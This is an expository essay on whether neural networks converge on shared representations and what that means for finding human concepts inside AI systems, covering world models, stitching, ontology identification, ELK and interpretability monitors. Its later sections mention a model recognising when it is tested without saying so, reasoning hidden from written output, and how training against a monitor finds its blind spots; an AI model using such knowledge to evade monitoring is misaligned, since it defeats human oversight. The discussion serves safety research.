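Most of the networks discussed so far learned from fixed collections of pictures or text. A world model instead learns to predict what will happen next if an agent takes a particular action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this task makes networks converge when they start with different descriptions of the same scene.

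The experiment used seven image networks that had already been trained on pictures in different ways and were kept unchanged. Each was connected to a new network, called a predictor, which learned to forecast the image network's next output from its recent outputs and the agent's actions. All the predictors had the same design. They were trained in five simulated environments, which involved moving through a maze, getting around a wall, pushing an object, and handling rope or loose grains.

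The predictor attached to the smallest version of DINOv2 was the most reliable at planning, so the researchers used it as a reference. Two other predictors were attached to quite different image networks: SigLIP, which had learned by matching pictures with text, and MAE, which had learned by reconstructing pictures. During training, both predictors came to share more of the reference's nearest neighbours in most environments.

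Li and colleagues checked whether the predictors agreed only because their image networks already did. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed less than their image networks did, but their agreement often rose again by the tenth round. Over the same period, the predictors generally didn't become more like their own image networks. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have created new agreement. This is some of the better evidence that the world shapes representations, since the networks learned about simulated physics rather than what people chose to say or photograph.

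The predictor attached to ResNet, an older type of image network, did not converge with the others. It was also the worst planner in most environments, succeeding in 26% of the pushing tasks compared with 90% for the reference. But poor performance can't fully explain the lack of convergence, because in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time. That was slightly more often than the predictors attached to the three larger versions of DINOv2, even though those predictors agreed with the reference much more closely.

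Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, because ResNet processes pictures differently from the other image networks. But the predictors were all built alike, and ResNet affected its predictor only through the features it supplied, so for the predictor this is a difference in sensors. The gap remained after ten rounds of training, and the same broad pattern was still present after about 50.

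Within each environment, every predictor learned the same dynamics from the same kind of recordings. The researchers varied how the predictors saw the world but not who or what had selected the data, which limits what the experiment can show about the shared-data explanation.

### Models of molecules and materials

Data about atoms have less in common with internet data than photographs do. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them trained on data about molecules, materials or proteins. Some took the positions of atoms in space as input, and others took a chemical formula written as a string of letters and symbols. The researchers also included general language models, and measured agreement between models with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are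 near neighbours in both.

Models that read strings agreed with models that used atomic positions, and their agreement scores were higher than the best Huh and colleagues had found between pictures and text. This is less surprising given that the test molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contained most of the information in the positions. Huh and colleagues' theory predicts convergence under this condition, when each observation corresponds to one underlying event.

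Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the best one. In tests on small molecules, MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted their energies well but was only weakly similar to the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works for such molecules but doesn't generalise. It also did worse than one of those models on a broader test.

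In the most relevant result, models tested on familiar materials resembled each other more if they shared training data than if they shared an architecture. For example, models with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset were more like models with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than like eSEN models trained on other data. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture resembled each other most. Training data and architecture are the two main influences in the shared-data explanation.

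On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models also agreed closely, as measured by how much of one representation we can recover from another, but their predictions were poor. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had all missed the same important information. Usama and Chang's result on hard problems may have a similar cause. When models agree because they have missed the same information, their agreement isn't evidence that they have found the natural description of an object.

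This study compared existing models and was not a controlled experiment, although some pairs of models differed mainly in their data or mainly in their design. Most of the models that use atomic positions also share a human theory, because they learned from calculations based on density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. Physicists chose which structures to calculate and which approximations to make.

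### Translating between networks

Researchers can test whether one network's representations are useful in another, rather than scoring how similar they are. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the vectors that some language models use to summarise a passage. They trained a system to convert one model's embeddings into another's without showing it both models' embeddings of the same passage. The system had to learn the conversion from the overall arrangement of each model's embeddings.

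In one reported test, the researchers translated embeddings into those of a model called GTR and looked for the correct match among 8,192 passages. The correct passage came first 99% of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. Optimal transport, a standard method for matching two sets of points without known pairs, gave 2,774.

This agreement is much stronger than what Schnaus and colleagues found when they matched pictures with captions without using known pairs. Jha and colleagues' result is also hard to attribute to flexible fitting, because the system had no correct pairs to fit. However, both models had learned from human writing, so they might well organise it alike whether or not it describes the world accurately.

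### Joining two networks

Another method, called model stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Researchers train a small connecting layer, leave everything else fixed, and check whether the combined network still works. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained on the same task in different ways lost very little accuracy when joined. Many researchers took this as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. Li and colleagues also joined pairs of their predictors, and several combinations could still plan well.

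But the connecting layer can make networks look more alike than they are. If researchers train it only to get the right final answer, it may feed the second network values unlike those it normally produces. The combined network can then work well even though the two networks' representations don't match. *How not to Stitch Representations* found that this method could fail the basic check of identifying corresponding layers in two networks of the same design. It recommends training the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's usual representations instead.

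Even when two networks can be joined successfully, they may not have the same concepts. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses a result by Smith, Mannering and Marcu, who joined networks that used different visual cues to solve the same task. The combined networks worked, but the researchers called the resulting similarity misleading.

For example, suppose that in a set of pictures every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network learns to recognise the animals, and another learns to recognise the ground. By the later layers, each has reduced the picture to one of two answers, so a connecting layer only has to match "cow" with "grass" and "camel" with "sand". The combined network will do very well on these pictures but fail when shown a cow on a beach. *Grounding Functional Similarity* therefore recommends checking which inputs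 lead to a given internal state, as well as what the later layers can do with that state.

Simple algebra also shows that networks can behave identically with different internals. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W₁ to get its representation, then multiplies the representation by W₂ to get its output. For any reversible table M,

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

The network on the right has the representation MW₁x instead of W₁x, but the two networks always give the same output. If M stretches some directions much more than others, an input can have quite different nearest neighbours in the two networks. Usama and Chang cite a more general analysis by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), who proved that in linear networks like these, similarity of behaviour can be completely unrelated to similarity of representation.

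In this example, a linear map translates one representation into the other, so by the loosest standards the concepts are the same. The cow and camel networks differ in a more important way, because no relabelling turns the concept of grass into the concept of a cow. Stitching can distinguish these cases only if the test includes pictures in which the two cues conflict.

Networks can share information but use it differently, or perhaps not use it at all. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's representations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed the information the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. The classifier's advantage is too small to show much about shared concepts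 of correctness, but the experiment does test whether a shared feature affects behaviour, which similarity scores do not.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In most of these studies, the world and the human selection of data change together, or neither changes. A better experiment would vary them separately. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with different regularities. For example, objects with the same shape might behave alike in one world, and objects with the same texture might behave alike in the other. The researchers could then collect pictures from each world in two ways: by imitating human photographers, who keep interesting objects in the centre of the frame, and by pointing a camera in random directions at random times.

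The researchers would train networks of the same design on each of the four collections, then compare the networks. The explanations make opposite predictions about which pairs should agree most.

| Networks compared | If the world drives agreement | If human selection drives agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, different selection | More alike | Less alike |
| Different worlds, same selection | Less alike | More alike |

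Both influences would probably have some effect, so the useful result would be their relative size. The researchers would need untrained copies of the networks, calibrated scores and several architectures. They would have to test every network on pictures from all four collections, because networks can agree on unfamiliar inputs just by missing the same things. Replacing some of the cameras with depth or infrared sensors would show how much the results depend on the instrument. A simulator reflects its programmers' choices, so the experiment would be worth repeating in real places, with people's photographs in one collection and pictures from automatic cameras in the other.

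Of the studies described here, Raugel and colleagues' comes closest to this design, because they trained one architecture from scratch on equal amounts of very different data. But their satellite and microscope images differed from people's photographs in subject, instrument and selection all at once, and they compared the networks with brains instead of with one another. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues knew exactly what their networks had in common, but they used a very simple invented world. Li and colleagues showed that learning the same dynamics can create agreement, but they didn't train predictors on differently selected data.

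Comparing Raugel and colleagues' three networks directly would be a next step that takes little compute, because they are already trained. If the satellite and microscope networks agreed with the photograph network only about edges and textures, that would fit the shared-data explanation. If they also agreed about which objects in new photographs belong together, and agreed much more than untrained copies do, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to what people choose to photograph.

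## What this means for finding human concepts inside an AI system

Suppose we want an AI system to make diamonds. We can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the AI predicts the results of its actions with its own model of matter, which may contain nothing that matches our description of a carbon atom. Finding what in that model, if anything, corresponds to our word "diamond" is a case of ontology identification. We are unlikely to manage this for human welfare if we can't do it for diamonds.

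### An agent that wants diamonds

The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties, using diamonds as an example. People might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model because it represents them in an unfamiliar form.

The article illustrates the first difficulty with hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their agent's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours, and it can consider only universes made of such atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have smaller parts. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself built of basic atoms, is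 simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation and ignore ours.

A sensible agent would redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons and continue as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no general formula for it.

Nobody would build such a rigid agent, but a milder version of the problem could arise in practice. A realistic AI would describe the world at several levels, reasoning about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and each such improvement could break the link between its goal and what its programmers had in mind.

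A commenter on the article objected that the problem arises only because the programmers in the example write the definition of diamond by hand. If an AI learned from experience what the word "programmer" refers to, the same learning process should keep the reference up to date when its model of physics changes. This seems right, and it fits modern networks, whose concepts nobody writes by hand. But it answers only the first difficulty, because an AI could keep track of diamonds through every change in its model while we still didn't know where in the model to look for them.

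### Translating between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt at a general method. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its old goal has no clear meaning. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no atoms in it, the definition fails. The concept of temperature still applies quite well in the new model, since radiation can have a temperature just as gases can. Part of the problem is therefore that the programmers defined the goal by what temperature consists of in one kind of system.

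De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The method looks for a translation in each direction, chosen so that either model can predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible. The best of ten computer searches matched the new squares to the old ones like this:

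| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end of the corridor, the goal translates perfectly. If the goal was to stay in the left half, meaning old squares 1 and 2, the translation counts the new middle square as about half a success. No better translation could determine whether that square should count, because the old model had no middle square and the goal never covered it. A goal carries over to a new model if every state in that model either clearly meets the goal or clearly doesn't.

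The ends translate cleanly partly because the agent can detect when it has reached one. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that both models are small tables anyone can read. Someone trying to understand an AI's model can't rely on either assumption.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), addresses the problem of translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's. In its main example, an AI learns to predict what a camera will show inside a vault that holds a diamond, so its model probably represents whether the diamond is there. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, people watching would notice nothing, but the AI's model might contain the information that the diamond was gone.

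The obvious approach is to train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal activity, but people can train it only on cases where they know the answer. This training could produce a reporter that translates what the AI's model implies about the diamond, or one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would give the same answers throughout training and disagree only when the camera was misleading, which is when the answer matters most.

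This difficulty remains even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The diamond's presence in the vault and an observer's belief about it are both ordinary human concepts, and a capable AI would have uses for both. Convergence would make it likely that the network contains the right variable, but we could still mistake the other one for it.

### What each view predicts

The views about abstraction in the earlier sections lead to different expectations about what researchers will find.

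| View | An AI trained on human data and tasks | An AI with other sensors or goals |
|---|---|---|
| The world determines the useful concepts | Some variable matches "diamond" | Some variable matches "diamond" |
| Concepts depend on sensors and tasks | Some variable matches "diamond" | There may be no match |
| Only coarse concepts match | Something matches "gemstone", but the finer divisions differ | The match is at least as coarse |

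The first two views make the same predictions about nearly every AI now in use, so finding human concepts in today's language models can't show which view is right. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't show this either, because it applies only to what both learners observe.

Even if a matching variable exists, researchers may not be able to find it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth grants that a system could perform perfectly with its concepts encrypted. He still expects to find readable concepts, because training tends to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the network's parameters change slightly.

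The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions a finding that may support this. Networks can memorise random images with random labels, but this takes them longer than learning from real images. That suggests training reaches structured solutions more easily, although it doesn't show that people would recognise the structure.

### Redirecting an AI's goal

Wentworth hopes to use natural abstractions to change what an AI pursues. He assumes that the AI contains a general search process, which takes a target and looks for actions that would achieve it. Researchers would find where the AI represents its target and replace that target with the AI's representation of what people actually want, which they would also have to find. If they wanted the AI to pursue diamonds, for example, they could use its own concept of a diamond instead of defining one in terms of quarks.

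In the 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Soto worried that an AI's concepts might depend on its goals. By the time researchers look inside, the AI might already have a goal involving some odd arrangement of molecules, and its concepts might have changed to track it. Researchers could check for this throughout training, but that works only if concepts change slowly enough. If concepts depended very strongly on goals, researchers might need a trillion checks. Soto guesses that the dependence isn't that strong.

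Goal-dependence could also help. An AI that has practised only human-scale tasks would have concepts suited to those tasks, so it might find it hard to form a goal about molecules. If it did form one, it would probably pursue it badly, and further training might remove the goal. Soto also raises this possibility.

Wentworth replied that a dangerous or very useful AI would be generally intelligent, and so able to learn almost any natural abstraction when it needed one. People have the same ability, so even if an AI cared about strange molecular patterns, researchers could learn the concept once they paid attention to it. Wentworth also expects such an AI to understand the general properties of human beings, since these are relevant to many other things.

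But a commenter on the exchange objected that learning one concept may require learning many others first. Nobody could explain inflation to someone with no concept of money, and an AI's concepts might rest on many layers that people lack. Researchers also wouldn't know the AI's goal in advance, so they wouldn't know which of a vast number of concepts to study. This is a strong objection to any plan that needs quick answers, though people might still be able to understand the AI's concepts eventually.

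Another commenter distinguished an AI's final goal from the means it uses. Almost any goal requires an AI to predict people and gather resources, so it will need many ordinary concepts. But its final goal might have no short description in human terms. If researchers can't recognise that goal, they may not know what to overwrite or what else they would break.

A partial answer is that we can often locate something before we can read it. Wentworth gives the example of a tree species. People worked out that the trees must share some inherited information long before anyone could sequence their DNA. Researchers might similarly identify an AI's target by its role in the search, without understanding what the target means. But this works only if the AI has a separate search process with a replaceable target, and the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't imply that it does.

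### Two reasons for optimism

People may expect to find human concepts in AI systems for either of two reasons. One is that the structure of reality leads any capable learner to similar concepts. The other is that current systems learn from human writing and photographs, and so absorb the human concepts in them.

Both reasons imply that today's language models will be fairly easy to understand, but the first should hold for any capable AI, however it learned, while the second depends on how companies happen to train their models. The second could stop applying if future systems learned mainly from their own experiments, from instruments that work at other scales, or by competing against copies of themselves. Anyone who relies on it should retest their tools after every major change in training, because those tools might fail on the new models.

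The shared-data explanation in the previous section casts doubt on the first reason but not the second. Testing the first reason requires a capable network that has learned nothing from human data, and one exists for chess.

### Concepts from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never studied a human game. It plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for familiar concepts and new ones.

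The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's representation. For a familiar concept, they looked for a simple direction along which positions with the concept scored higher than positions without it, then tested it on new positions. In one late layer, these directions ranked pairs of new positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, and 76% of the time for quantities people had built into another chess program, Stockfish. A random direction would be right about half the time.

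AlphaZero had therefore learned many human concepts without any human games to copy. This is good evidence that human data isn't the only source of agreement. But it doesn't show which of the first two views in the table is right, because AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and goal, and people invented the game.

To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that separated the two at every move. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose the full version's moves more often in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts weren't distinctive of AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2% of the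 original candidates.

That doesn't mean people could never learn the other 98%. Some of the rejected directions probably applied to only a single position and were hardly concepts. But the grandmasters in the next stage saw only concepts that another network had already learned.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

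| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may also have improved by learning to distrust the natural-looking move, without grasping the concept behind the better one.

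The details of two concepts are more informative than the totals. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. This weakens the opponent's king enough to make a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles but found it in two of the four new ones. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found the right move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right move in a later one, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept.

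The results fit both Wentworth's reply to Soto and the objection to it. Some of the world's best players apparently learned a few of AlphaZero's concepts from a handful of examples. But these concepts largely recombined ideas that grandmasters already knew, such as space and recapturing pieces. A beginner would have had to learn those ideas first, and an AI with a different goal might build on ideas that no human expert has.

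### Reading a network's activity as text

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so on any of the three views they should contain at least coarse versions of human concepts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how well researchers at the AI company Anthropic can read the models' internal activity. For years the team mainly tried to break networks into understandable components and explain how those components produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on this method, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

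The team has therefore turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The work is urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

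One of the translation methods, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the network's later output, and uses this to list the words that the activity makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates. It recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did, while still using only one linear map for each layer. So some of these concepts are quite easy to find with a suitable method.

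Another method, the natural language autoencoder, produces whole descriptions instead of single words. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that this method revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, even when it didn't write this down. According to the same review, the Jacobian lens revealed a small set of concepts that models can put into words and that affect their multi-step reasoning, alongside more automatic processing.

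These results support the prediction that human concepts exist in such models and that researchers can find them. They don't show which reason for optimism is correct, because the models learned from human text. They also don't rule out alien concepts. A method that translates everything into words will give the nearest words even when none fits well. If a model had divided "diamond" into two categories that no person uses, the method might translate both as "diamond".

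The difficulty of explaining a network completely is also hard to interpret. It could mean that networks contain many concepts with no human counterpart. But even a network made entirely of familiar concepts might be too large and tangled to explain, just as knowing every word in a legal code doesn't make it easy to work out how the laws interact.

### When a coarse match is enough

Whether an imperfect match matters depends on what we want the AI to do with the concept. Suppose an AI's concept of diamond covers any carbon atoms with the right bonds, however many neutrons they have. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines carbon this way, which includes carbon-14, a radioactive form with two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, and natural diamonds are so old that they contain practically none.

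If a jeweller asks the AI to separate diamonds from glass, the match is good enough, because the AI and the jeweller will sort every stone in the shop the same way. It doesn't matter that they have never agreed about carbon-14, or that they might disagree about which two diamonds are most alike.

If the jeweller instead asks for the heaviest diamond that will fit a particular ring, the same concept could fail badly. A carbon-14 atom weighs about 17% more than an ordinary carbon atom and forms the same bonds, so a sufficiently capable AI would make the stone from carbon-14. The stone would meet the definition perfectly, but nobody would want to wear it, because each gram would undergo about 165 billion radioactive decays a second.

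The second task is harder because the AI searches for an extreme case instead of judging an ordinary one. Suppose an AI's concept and ours disagree about one candidate in a thousand. If the AI picks a candidate at random, the chance of a bad choice is 0.1%. Now suppose it examines 10,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If the candidates we would reject tend to score highest, as the carbon-14 diamonds do, the chance that it picks one of them is

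1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Monitoring an AI is more like the jeweller's first request. A monitor that usually recognises deception can be useful even if its concept of deception is wrong in some cases, provided nobody trains the AI to avoid setting it off. Such training would search for the cases the monitor gets wrong. Redirecting an AI's goal is like the second request from the start, because the AI would search for whatever best satisfies the concept that researchers gave it. So the coarse agreement that researchers have measured so far supports monitoring much better than it supports Wentworth's plan.

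Some human concepts have no settled boundary, so a better translation wouldn't resolve every such case. Arbital compares carbon-14 to the question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. An AI that came across a case like this would have to ask us, because it couldn't find the answer in our existing concept, just as de Blanc's agent couldn't find the middle square in its old map of the corridor.
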